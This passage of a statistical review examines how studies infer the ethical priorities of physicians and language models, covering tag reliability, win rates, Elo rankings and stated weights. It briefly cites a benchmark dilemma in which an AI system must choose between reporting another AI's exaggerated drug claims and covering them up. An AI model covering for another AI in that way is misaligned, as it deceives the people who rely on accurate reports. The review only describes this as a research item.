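This approach is less affected by low statistical power than testing each doctor separately, because doctors with similar choices contribute to the same estimates. It also shows how priorities differ, whereas counting rejections shows only how many doctors crossed a threshold. Finally, it allows for a separate group who weight the principles equally, estimated here at about 53 doctors.

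Still, the 12.5% line is a benchmark for describing the groups, not a test of whether the holistic group's weights are equal. Percentages that must add up to 100 also hide the overall size of the weights, as value profiles do, so doctors who chose rather inconsistently could look holistic too. The benchmark also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. If the oldest patient had been 70 instead of 89, age would probably have seemed less important.

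The eight factors are also facts about patients, not ethical principles. The family's views may be relevant to autonomy, since British doctors must consult relatives about the wishes of a patient who can't decide. But a doctor could favour younger patients out of beneficence, because they are more likely to recover, or out of a view about justice, because they have lived fewer years. Bassford and colleagues can show that age strongly influenced these decisions without showing which principle, if any, was behind it. VALUEPRISM's tags are an attempt to make the connection between factors and principles explicit.

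*Physician preparedness for resource allocation decisions under pandemic conditions* reports a survey of Canadian physicians in April 2020. Respondents had to say which of two patients should get the only ventilator, on a five-point scale from "definitely" one patient to "definitely" the other. The patients in each pair differed in one or two characteristics, such as age or other illnesses. On average, the physicians leaned significantly towards one patient in every comparison except the one about gender (p = 0.06).

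These tests can show whether each characteristic affects the average choice, but not whether different characteristics have equal weight. The averages can also hide opposite preferences among physicians, just as pooled votes can. With 164 respondents and a p-value of 0.06 for gender, a small average preference remains quite possible, so the result does not show that gender made no difference.

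## What changes when the cases are relabelled

In VALUEPRISM, the tags connect the facts about a patient to the four principles. The likelihood-ratio test uses only the answers and the value differences, and the value differences come entirely from the tags. A result on equal weights therefore holds for one labelling of the 50 cases, and the same answers could give a different result under another.

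### One changed tag

Take the newborn on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. Option 1 continues intensive care, as her parents want, and option 2 removes the breathing tube and provides comfort care. Suppose an annotator assigns these tags:

| Principle | Continue | Comfort care | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |
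| Justice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences sum to 0, so a decision-maker with equal weights would choose each option half the time. A second annotator thinks that keeping the child alive advances her well-being, so changes the beneficence tag for continuing from neutral to "promotes", which raises the sum to +1. The predicted chance of continuing is then 62% if every weight is 0.5 and 95% if every weight is 3.

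A doctor who nearly always continues treatment in cases like this one seems to favour autonomy under the first labelling, but under the second her choices match those of someone who gives the principles large, equal weights.

Neither annotator has made an obvious mistake. The child could survive, possibly with severe disability, and nobody can yet say how severe. Chandak and colleagues define a neutral option as one that does not "meaningfully engage" the principle, which leaves a lot to the annotator's judgement. Their definitions also overlap, because an option violates beneficence if it fails to pursue an available benefit and nonmaleficence if it fails to prevent foreseeable harm. Discharging the suicidal patient could easily do both, although the earlier calculation treated discharge as neutral towards beneficence.

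Relabelling cases can reverse the test's result. In the 48-case example, a doctor who sided with autonomy in seven of its eight conflicts with each rival principle had a statistic of 15.2, well above the cut-off of 7.81. Suppose that in each of those 24 conflicts, the option favouring autonomy also promotes a third principle that the annotator had marked as neutral. The differences in each case then sum to +1 in autonomy's favour. A shared weight of 1.95 predicts that the doctor will choose that option seven times in eight, as she did, so separate weights cannot improve the fit. The statistic falls to 0 and the p-value rises to 1.

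The relabelling takes 24 changes among 384 tags, or about 6%. If the extra tags are right, the doctor weights the principles equally and the original test was wrong to reject equal weighting, but if they are wrong, they hide a strong preference for autonomy. This is close to a worst case, because all the changes shift the result in the same direction.

### Eight physicians tag the cases again

GPT-5.2 proposed the original tags, and physicians corrected them during their review. To check the result, Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians tag the cases again without seeing the existing tags. These physicians had helped build or approve the benchmark, so they may have agreed with the original tags more often than newcomers would.

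On average, two annotators gave the same tag 59.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.527. The researchers used its ordinal version, which counts a disagreement between "promotes" and "violates" as worse than one between either of them and "neutral". In 83% of disagreements, one of the two annotators chose "neutral", so annotators chose opposite tags in only about 7% of comparisons.

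When the physicians thought a principle was relevant to an option, they mostly agreed on whether the option supported or went against it, but they often disagreed about whether it was relevant. The newborn's case shows that this milder disagreement is enough to change what equal weights predict.

The researchers then used majority vote to build a new set of 400 tags, one for each principle and option in the 50 cases.

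| Result of the vote | Tags | Tag used in the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the original tag | 220 | Original |
| Majority for a different tag | 38 | New |
| No majority | 142 | Original |

Keeping the original tag when there was no majority is a reasonable rule, but it makes the refitted profiles look more stable than they might be. The refit changed fewer than a tenth of the tags, even though more than a third had no majority. A stricter test would replace each of the 142 contested tags with one from a randomly chosen annotator, refit the weights, and repeat this many times.

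Even so, the 38 changes had a large effect on the models' profiles. The principle with the largest share stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four principles for only 2. If the new rankings had been unrelated to the old ones, about three models would have kept their top principle by chance.

Six models changed their top principle when the cases were relabelled, and narrow leads in the original profiles explain only some of these changes. Only four models (Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro) had originally favoured their top principle over the second by less than ten percentage points. At least two of the six that changed had therefore started with leads of more than 12 points.

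The order of the models by distance from the pooled physicians was more stable, with a Kendall's tau of 0.788 between the old and new rankings. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair, and is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.788 means 59 pairs kept their order and 7 switched. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest away.

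Distances between the physicians' profile and the models' profiles are probably more stable because both depend on the same tags. Changing a tag can move both in the same direction, which cancels some of the effect. This doesn't happen in the test of equal weights, which compares every decision-maker with a fixed standard.

Chandak and colleagues report profiles and rankings for the new tags but no new likelihood-ratio tests, so we don't know whether the test would still reject equal weights for 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. We can't tell from the rankings, because a model whose top principle changes from beneficence to justice may have unequal weights under both labellings, and a model that keeps its ranking may have a much smaller gap between its weights. The researchers have already fitted four weights to the new tags, so they would only need to fit the one-weight model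 to run the tests.

### Which way wrong tags push the weights

Random mistakes usually make weights look smaller. *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) gives the example of a linear model with one binary predictor. If the predictor is recorded wrongly 10% of the time, regardless of the outcome, the estimated effect shrinks by 20%.

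In the 48-case design, if autonomy truly wins 75% of its conflicts but the annotator has attached the two principles to the wrong options in a random tenth of cases, autonomy will seem to win 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% of the time. Its lead over an even split falls from 25 points to 20. This 20% loss is twice the error rate because each mistake removes a case that counted correctly and adds one that counts the wrong way. The weight gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85, and the test's power falls from 54% to about 35%. *A unit-level small area model with misclassified covariates* (2016) also lists loss of power among the usual effects of measurement error.

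Mislabelling of this kind makes a failure to reject even weaker evidence for equal weights. A rejection would be safe if the true gap were always at least as large as the estimated one, but it may be smaller when several of a model's predictors contain errors. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* describes how errors in one predictor can bias the estimated effect of another in either direction.

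Equal weights can appear unequal if some principles are labelled less reliably than others. Suppose a doctor gives every principle a weight of 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each case involves only one principle, which VALUEPRISM does not allow. She sides with that principle 73% of the time. If annotators attach the justice tag to the wrong option in a fifth of the justice cases, she will seem to side with justice only 64% of the time. Her fitted weight for justice will be about 0.57, while the other three stay at about 1.0.

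With 48 cases, 12 for each principle, the test would reject equal weights for this doctor about 7% of the time, barely above the intended 5%. With 480 cases, it would reject them about 33% of the time. More data make the estimates more precise, but they remain centred on the wrong weights.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diet, which they measure poorly and often study in very large groups. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) notes that larger samples make spurious associations easier to detect. In psychology, Westfall and Yarkoni's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) examines claims that one trait predicts an outcome even after accounting for another. It calculates how the false-positive rate of such claims depends on the reliability of the two measures, the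 correlations involved and the sample size.

The language models are more exposed to this problem than the physicians because they repeat answers, but adding physicians doesn't remove it. All 37 decision-makers share one set of tags, so a mistake in the tags affects every fit. If the annotators consistently missed one principle, many physicians with equal weights could fail the test together, and eleven rejections among 25 would be less surprising.

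Some cases may also have no correct tag. Two physicians can disagree about whether more intensive care benefits the newborn because they have different ideas of a good life. If a physician weights the four principles equally but would have tagged the cases differently, the test may reject equal weights for her. The researcher would then report a disagreement about what the options do as a difference in priorities. Fitting a physician's answers to tags she had assigned herself would help separate the two, although she might choose tags that justify her answers.

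### Removing tags at random

Chandak and colleagues also tested how much the profiles change when tags go missing. They reset each "promotes" or "violates" tag to neutral with a fixed probability, then refitted the weights to the same answers. They chose this change because most of the physicians' disagreements involved the neutral tag. The table gives the average change in each principle's share, in percentage points, across the 12 models and 20 random runs at each probability.

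| Principle | 5% of tags removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Beneficence | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Nonmaleficence | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Justice | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

These changes are small next to GPT-5.2's profile, in which beneficence leads by 53 points, but they matter more for models whose weights are nearly equal. If a model had four equal shares of 0.25, an average change of 3.5 points could raise one share to 0.32 and lower the others to about 0.227. The resulting weight gap of 0.09 would be nearly as large as the gap of 0.11 estimated for Mistral Large.

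The average Kendall's tau for the models' distances from the physicians fell from 0.791 with 5% of tags removed to 0.55 with 30% removed, in a separate set of 100 runs at each rate. With 30% removed, about 15 of the 66 pairs of models switched order.

This experiment is milder than the physicians' relabelling. It only removes tags, whereas an annotator can also add one, as in the newborn's case, or reverse one. It also removes tags at the same rate for every principle, so it provides little evidence about what happens if annotators label justice, for example, less reliably than autonomy. The average changes by principle in the table do not measure how reliable the original labels were.

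The experiment also starts from the original tags and makes them worse, so it cannot show what the profiles would look like with fewer mistakes. MC-SIMEX is designed to estimate that. As *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering* explains, the method simulates increasing amounts of misclassification, records how the estimates change, and extends the trend back to zero misclassification. To use it here, a researcher would need the probability that annotators record each true tag as something else. The re-annotation could provide rough figures, but only if the researcher treated some verdict, such as the majority's, as the truth.

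### Refits with a penalty on the weights

The researchers also refitted the profiles with different statistical methods. With Firth's method, the small-sample check mentioned earlier, the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from an original profile was only 0.000024.

Chandak and colleagues also tried ridge regression, at six penalty strengths, on the language models and the pooled physicians. Ridge regression subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. This pulls all four weights towards zero, so a strong enough penalty gives every decision-maker a nearly equal profile.

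| Ridge penalty | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the original profile | 0.00048 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

The profiles therefore don't depend on a fragile fit, at least under light penalties. But these refits all use the original tags, so any wrong tag is carried into the ordinary, Firth and ridge fits alike, and all three can produce similar but misleading weights.

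A ridge penalty can even add to the effect of random mislabelling. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which studies checks for racial bias that rely on guesses about people's race, explains the standard theory for continuous predictors. Under that theory, random measurement error shrinks the estimates much as a ridge penalty does, so adding a penalty would shrink them again. The paper adds that this approximation may not hold for misclassified categories such as wrong tags. One reason is that a tag that should be +1 can only be wrong in one direction, so the error depends on the true value.

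In the 48-case example, a light penalty would barely change the weights fitted with or without the 24 extra tags. The first fit would still point to equal weights and the second to a strong preference for autonomy.

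## Pairwise win rates and the effect of context

The tags in VALUEPRISM are hard to settle partly because annotators must judge how each option relates to all four principles. A simpler design gives each option a single label, so every dilemma sets one principle against another, and the researcher counts how often each one wins:

win rate of a principle = dilemmas in which the decision-maker sided with it / dilemmas in which it was one of the two options

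The 48-case example has this form, so if the weights are equal, the expected win rate is 50% in every pair. On the log-odds scale, a win rate of 57% means a difference of 0.28 between two weights, and 70% means 0.85.

The 50% benchmark holds only if the dilemmas are balanced. If the writers tend to pair a desperate shortage with a small benefit to the patient, someone who weights the principles equally will side with justice more than half the time. Even a slight tilt of 0.28 in the average dilemma would raise that rate from 50% to 57%.

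### Justice in the rare-disease study

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, used this design to study 11 language models. Four of the researchers, including Chandak, also worked on VALUEPRISM. The team had GPT-4.1 write short dilemmas, each built around a real rare disease and a chosen pair of principles. Language models playing a clinician and a bioethicist criticised the drafts, and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed those that remained, leaving 208 vignettes. Each of the 11 models answered each vignette once, with a single letter and no explanation.

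In one vignette, a 35-year-old woman with an inherited disease that stiffens her legs asks for an experimental gene therapy. It might improve her mobility, but it has irreversibly harmed nearly as many patients as it has helped. Giving her the therapy counts as a win for autonomy, and advising against it counts as a win for nonmaleficence. A model that recommended the therapy because it might help her walk would be acting on beneficence, but its choice would still count as a win for autonomy.

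Justice had the highest win rate in all 11 models, from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. The winning option most often distributed resources equally and less often gave priority to the sickest or the most disadvantaged.

Win rates for the other principles are harder to compare because the principles had different opponents. The final set has no vignettes that pair justice with nonmaleficence, since none passed the checks and review. DeepSeek-V3 chose nonmaleficence in 58% of the conflicts involving that principle, but these were all with autonomy or beneficence. Autonomy and beneficence were also paired with justice, the strongest opponent.

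Zhao and colleagues present the win rates as descriptions. They do not test whether any rate differs from 50%, or whether the four principles have equal weights. We can work out how many vignettes such a test would need. To distinguish a true win rate of 57% from 50% with 80% power at the 5% threshold:

vignettes needed = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.57 × 0.43))² / 0.07² ≈ 400

Here 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 from the power, and 0.07 is the difference to detect.

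Only some of the 208 vignettes include justice as an option. The paper's regression analysis of three GPT models used 357 responses to these vignettes, or 119 per model. With 119 vignettes, a test would distinguish a true rate of 57% from 50% only about a third of the time. The table gives our calculations for the lowest and highest rates.

| Model | Justice win rate | 95% interval | p-value against 50% | Vignettes needed for 80% power |
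|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 48% to 66% | 0.14 | about 400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 61% to 78% | below 0.0001 | about 47 |

Qwen3-14B's answers are therefore compatible with either an even split between justice and the competing principles or a fairly strong preference for justice. DeepSeek-V3's answers are not compatible with an even split.

Eleven models had the same top principle, but this is not necessarily strong evidence of a shared priority, because they all answered the same 119 vignettes. If the justice options happened to be worded slightly more persuasively, every model would lean the same way. Answers from clinicians would have helped to check this, but the researchers have not yet collected any.

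### Who makes the decision

In each vignette, the decision-maker is a committee, a medical team or an individual. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the type of decision-maker was associated with the principle the models chose, using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The association was 0.504, and they class values of 0.40 or more as large. It was 0.206 for the patient's role in the decision, 0.181 for the patient's age, and 0.067 for which model was answering.

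The 0.504 figure is hard to interpret because most of the vignettes about committees are also about justice. We reconstructed the numbers below from the paper's percentages and response counts.

| Who decides | Vignettes | Justice is an option | Justice is not an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 124 | 108 | 16 |
| Medical team | 37 | 9 | 28 |
| Individual | 47 | 2 | 45 |

A model can choose justice only when one of the options represents it. If a model decided every vignette by coin toss, it would choose justice in about 44% of the committee vignettes and 2% of the individual ones. We calculate that Cramér's V would then be at least 0.29, which the researchers would call a medium effect, even though who decides would have no influence on the model's choices. The researchers treat Cramér's V as a descriptive measure, not a formal test.

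Their regression avoids this problem by including only the vignettes in which a given principle is an option. For the three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did (95% interval 3.41 to 9.56), and 3.72 times as high when a medical team decided.

But autonomy's opponents also change with the decision-maker. In the committee vignettes its opponent is probably justice most of the time, while in the individual ones it is almost always beneficence or nonmaleficence. Suppose a model's weights never change, and that it sides with autonomy in 31% of conflicts with justice. (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sided with justice about 69% of the time.) If it sides with autonomy in 60% of conflicts with the other two principles, the odds ratio is:

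(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.31 / 0.69) = 3.3

If the figure were 72% instead of 60%, the ratio would be 5.7. Constant weights could therefore produce much, and possibly all, of the reported effect.

The opposite explanation also fits the data. Of the 357 responses to vignettes involving justice, 324 (91%) concerned committee decisions. Hospital committees often have to divide scarce resources, so a model might favour justice when a committee decides and favour the patient's wishes when the patient decides. In that case the high win rate for justice would mostly reflect the committee setting. Zhao and colleagues prefer this interpretation, which they call "authority bias". They also say they cannot reliably estimate how the decision-maker affects choices about justice, because only six responses (two vignettes, each answered by three models) involved an individual decision-maker.

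The intervals are also too narrow, because the regression treats three models' answers to the same vignette as independent. If the three models always agreed, the interval for autonomy would run from about 2.3 to 14, which is still clearly above 1. The odds of choosing beneficence were 4.23 times as high for individuals as for committees, but a similar correction would widen the interval for this ratio to about 0.8 to 24, which includes 1, so there might be no effect.

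### Changing only the context

A researcher could separate the two explanations by writing each vignette in three versions that differ only in who decides. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran a similar experiment that varied other parts of the context, in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill", and wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members. Each version kept the same two options.

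Twenty-two models answered these versions, with varied question wording and option order. Most of the changes in context made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, the share who would break the rule also rose by about 12 percentage points when family members were involved.

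Context can therefore change a model's choices even when the options stay the same. These shifts are much smaller than the one in the rare-disease example, which was a rise from 31% to 72% (an odds ratio of 5.7). Who decides may matter more than the changes Sauter and Schirmer made, but the difference in size is another reason to suspect that different opponents explain part of the rare-disease result.

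Priorities can reasonably depend on who decides, since a committee that divides a budget has a duty to patients who are not present. But the result of any test that assumes constant weights will then depend on the mix of cases, as with the doctor who sided with autonomy only for adult patients.

Suppose a model sides with justice 70% of the time when a committee decides and 30% of the time otherwise. In the rare-disease set, where 108 of the 119 justice vignettes concern committees, it would side with justice about 66% of the time. A test against 50% would detect this difference more than 90% of the time, and a researcher would probably conclude that the model puts justice first. If half the vignettes concerned committees, the same model would side with justice 50% of the time and would seem to have no preference.

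A researcher could avoid this by fitting separate weights for each kind of decision-maker, but the four-weight model would then have 12 weights. A physician who answered Chandak and colleagues' 50 cases would supply about four decisions per weight. In the rare-disease set, only two vignettes could inform the weight of justice when an individual decides. Researchers can address this by balancing principles and contexts when they write the vignettes, since no analysis can recover comparisons that the set barely contains.

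### Ranking values by their wins

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used pairwise dilemmas to rank a longer list of 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care, for more than 20 models. Their collection, AIRiskDilemmas, contains 3,000 dilemmas with two actions each, each action resting on one or more values. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has exaggerated the benefits of an experimental drug. Choosing to report this counts as a win for truthfulness, and choosing to cover it up counts as a win for protecting the sick children who depend on the drug.

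Chiu and colleagues used these wins to calculate Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the games between them, a difference of 0.58 in log-odds. Elo ratings are therefore weights on a different scale, and equal priorities would mean 16 equal ratings.

The researchers convert the ratings into ranks but do not test whether the ratings are equal. A ranking alone is no evidence against equal priorities, since chance would produce one anyway. Privacy's first or second place in every leading model they tested is more informative, although those models all answered the same dilemmas. The figure of 3,000 dilemmas also needs some caution, because they grew out of 1,040 short questions, so about three on average share an origin.

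*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same dilemmas and calculates its Elo ratings by resampling. The same method could test whether the ratings are equal if a researcher resampled the original questions, each together with all the dilemmas based on it.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses a benchmark closer to uniform priorities. It compares four values in dilemmas from Reddit and interprets a win rate above 0.5 as a preference. By that rule, a value that wins 51 of 100 dilemmas is preferred, although deciding each dilemma by a fair coin flip would give it at least 51 wins 46% of the time.

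These rankings also depend on context. When Chiu and colleagues calculated separate ratings for actions that affect humans and actions that affect other AI systems, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average for humans, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. A single ranking of the 16 values averages over both situations.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking of principles. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

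A set fits a ranking if the model's preferences contain no cycles. An example of a cycle is treating disloyalty as worse than unfairness, unfairness as worse than injury, and injury as worse than disloyalty. Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a ranking. If the direction of every preference were random, only about one set in 416 would fit, so the choices clearly had some order.

That order was unstable. Reversing the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistent choices, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set of Grok's answers, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Averaging each model's 12 sets of answers produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but three of those rankings matched none of the model's individual sets.

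Circular preferences are hard to reconcile with fixed, clearly unequal weights. But a model with nearly equal weights could still show them if small details of wording decided the close calls. The models in this experiment had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more sensitive to such details. Zhao and colleagues likewise asked for only a letter, and they describe no run with the options reversed, so their win rates could have been affected by option order.

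### Half a million answers

Much larger samples solve only some of these problems. Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions*, studied the effect of people's social background, which should seldom matter. An earlier account of the study, *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*, describes 100 scenarios, each a choice between two of five principles. The fifth was utilitarianism, which favours the greatest total benefit. Nine models answered each scenario ten times without a social description and ten times with each of 53 descriptions, for about half a million answers. Every model changed its answers when the descriptions were added (p < 0.001).

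The test's null hypothesis is that the descriptions make no difference, so rejecting it does not show that the principles have unequal weights. The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the change. Each model gave about 54,000 answers. If we split these into two equal groups and treat the answers as independent, a difference as small as 50% versus 51.4% is enough for a p-value of 0.001.

Models chose the utilitarian option in 6.7% of answers when the description was "Black Transgender woman (she/her)" and in 17.0% when it was "Billionaires". The odds were nearly three times as high for billionaires. These were the lowest and highest rates among 53 descriptions, but with 9,000 independent answers for each description, we would expect chance alone to produce a spread of only about 1.5 percentage points.

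The 95% interval for billionaires, 16.3% to 17.8%, is about as wide as 9,000 independent answers would give, but these answers were not independent because they came from only 100 scenarios. If all the answers to each scenario agreed, an interval that accounted for the choice of scenarios would run from about 10% to 24%. The comparison between descriptions is more reliable than either percentage because every description appeared with the same 100 scenarios.

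The study also reports that models chose justice and nonmaleficence in more than 30% of answers each. These shares are above the 20% that an equal split among five principles would give, but they do not by themselves show a preference, because they also depend on how often each principle was an option. A win rate counts only the dilemmas in which a principle was an option. If justice was an option in 60 of the 100 scenarios, a model that chose it in 30% of all answers had a win rate of 50% for justice.

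## Priorities that people and models state

Choice experiments infer priorities from decisions. Researchers can also ask people directly which principles matter most to them. Asking avoids the problem of tagging cases, but people may not act on the priorities they state.

### From pairwise ratings to weights

Page asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia (average age 21.5) to compare ethical principles in the abstract. She added confidentiality and truth-telling to the usual four, which gave six principles and 15 pairs. For each pair, the students chose the more important principle and rated how much more important it was, from 1 (equally important) to 9.

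Page turned these ratings into weights with Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision-making method. The table shows the ratings of one student, Person A. The 7 in the autonomy row means Person A strongly preferred autonomy to beneficence, so the matching cell in the beneficence row is 1/7.

| | Nonmal. | Justice | Autonomy | Benef. | Truth | Confid. | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
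| Nonmaleficence | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Justice | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Beneficence | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.11 |
| Truth-telling | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.06 |
| Confidentiality | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.19 |

The method starts with equal weights. It multiplies each rating in a row by the weight of the principle in that column, adds up the products for each row, and rescales the six totals to sum to one. It then repeats the calculation with the new weights until they stop changing. With Person A's final weights, the autonomy row totals 2.06 and all six rows total 7.76, so autonomy's weight stays at 2.06/7.76, or 0.27.

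Someone who rated every pair as equal would get six weights of 1/6, or 0.167. These stated weights are on a different scale from the weights fitted to choices. A stated weight twice as large as another is meant to represent twice the importance, while a difference between fitted weights represents log-odds.

Person A's ratings also contradict each other. Person A rated autonomy three times as important as justice, and justice three times as important as nonmaleficence. Autonomy should then be nine times as important as nonmaleficence, but Person A rated the two as equal. The consistency ratio measures such contradictions, from 0 for none to 1 for ratings as inconsistent as random ones. We calculate a ratio of about 0.28 for Person A. The students averaged 0.32, well above Saaty's recommended maximum of 0.10.

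Removing the most inconsistent students left the average weights unchanged, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain the group result, though it is a bigger problem for individual profiles. The method also has no standard form. *Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Schmidt, Babac and colleagues, 2016) examined how the method's results depend on the consistency threshold and the way researchers combine individual answers.

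### An average can hide opposite priorities

Nonmaleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25. The table also shows the weights of two more students, and how many students placed each principle in their top two when Page asked them to rank all six.

| Principle | Average weight | Ranked in top two | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 0.25 | 57% | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Justice | 0.16 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
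| Autonomy | 0.16 | 22% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 16% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 24% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | 17% | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Page compared the average weights with paired t-tests, which divide the average difference between two weights by its standard error. She applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance because each of the 15 tests could produce a false positive. The average weight for nonmaleficence differed significantly from that of each of the other five principles, with t-values from 4.75 to 7.05.

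Most of the other pairs did not differ. Page also reports that truth-telling weighed significantly less than autonomy, justice and confidentiality, but the t-values for those differences are only 1.88 to 2.52. By our calculation, a full correction for 15 tests requires a t-value of about 3.0, so only the five results for nonmaleficence would remain significant. Nonmaleficence weighed about 1.6 times as much as justice or autonomy, so Page overstates its lead when she writes in her discussion that it weighed twice as much as any other principle.

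The average weights for autonomy and justice differed by 0.00, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.03. This is good evidence that the two averages are close among students like these, and it is more informative than most failures to reject equality.

Page's result does not show that individual students weighted autonomy and justice equally. The difference between a student's weights for the two principles had a standard deviation of 0.15. If the differences roughly followed a normal distribution, about half the students had weights at least 0.10 apart. That gap is large, since an equal share is 0.167. Some students favoured autonomy and others favoured justice, so their differences cancelled out in the average. Inconsistent ratings probably account for part of the spread, but Page did not test whether any individual's weights were equal.

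Stated priorities also depend on the form of the question. Justice and confidentiality had the same average weight, but half the students ranked justice in their top two and only 16% ranked confidentiality there.

### Do stated weights predict judgements about cases?

Before comparing the principles, the students read four medical scenarios. These involved a child of Jehovah's Witnesses who needed a blood transfusion, a patient who wanted to end their own life, IVF, and a doctor's right to confidentiality when his patients might be at risk. On seven-point scales, the students rated how ethical the action in each scenario was and whether they would do the same.

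Page then correlated the six stated weights with the ethical ratings of the four scenarios. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was significant. For example, students who gave autonomy more weight judged the end-of-life case only slightly differently from other students (r = 0.12). The results were similar for what students said they would do. Page concludes that people say they value the principles but "do not actually use them directly in the decision making process".

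This conclusion rests on a failure to reject the null hypothesis, so the study's power matters here too. We calculated the chance that a single test with 94 people would detect a correlation of a given size.

| True correlation | Power with 94 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | about 780 |
| 0.2 | 49% | about 190 |
| 0.3 | 84% | about 85 |

A correlation of 0.2 can reflect a much stronger relationship if the measurements are unreliable. If half the variation in the stated weights and half the variation in the scenario ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and each test would miss it about half the time. Page does not report how reliable either measure was, but the consistency ratios suggest a good deal of noise in the weights.

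The 24 results together are stronger evidence for Page's view than any one of them. If every true correlation were zero, sampling error alone would give them a typical size of about 0.10, and their actual typical size is 0.08. A moderate relationship across all the principles and scenarios would have produced larger values. But there was little reason to expect a relationship in most of the 24 combinations, such as truth-telling and the blood transfusion, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in one or two of the relevant ones.

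Even a true correlation of zero would not show that people ignore the principles, because correlations depend on differences between people. If every student gave nonmaleficence the same heavy weight and relied on it in every case, that weight could not explain why some students judged a case more harshly than others. Students may also have changed the weights to suit each case, as Page suggests.

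Her results show that these students' abstract weights poorly predicted their judgements in these four scenarios. But four cases judged by psychology students cannot settle the broader question of whether clinicians use the principles.

### When every principle is important

People can avoid a trade-off even more easily when they rate each principle separately. Jöbges, Kumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Presentation of ethical criteria during medical decision-making for critically ill patients*, surveyed doctors with intensive-care experience at a Berlin university hospital. The 24 who returned usable answers rated 12 criteria for treatment decisions from 0 ("very unimportant") to 5 ("highly relevant").

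| Criterion | Average | Doctors who gave it 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient well-being and quality of life | 4.87 | 21 |
| Patient autonomy | 4.83 | 20 |
| Not causing harm | 4.50 | 15 |
| Fair distribution of resources | 3.83 | 5 |

One doctor changing one rating by one point would account for the difference between the ratings for well-being and autonomy. At least 17 of the 24 doctors must have given both criteria a 5. Those doctors might still disagree completely about a suicidal patient who wants to leave hospital, because their ratings don't show which criterion should prevail when the two conflict.

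A statistical test could not have found a difference between well-being and autonomy either. At most seven doctors rated the two differently, and if seven did, four favoured well-being and three favoured autonomy. The ratings were nearly tied mostly because the scale stopped at 5. They are more informative about fair distribution, which most doctors considered important but few considered highly relevant.

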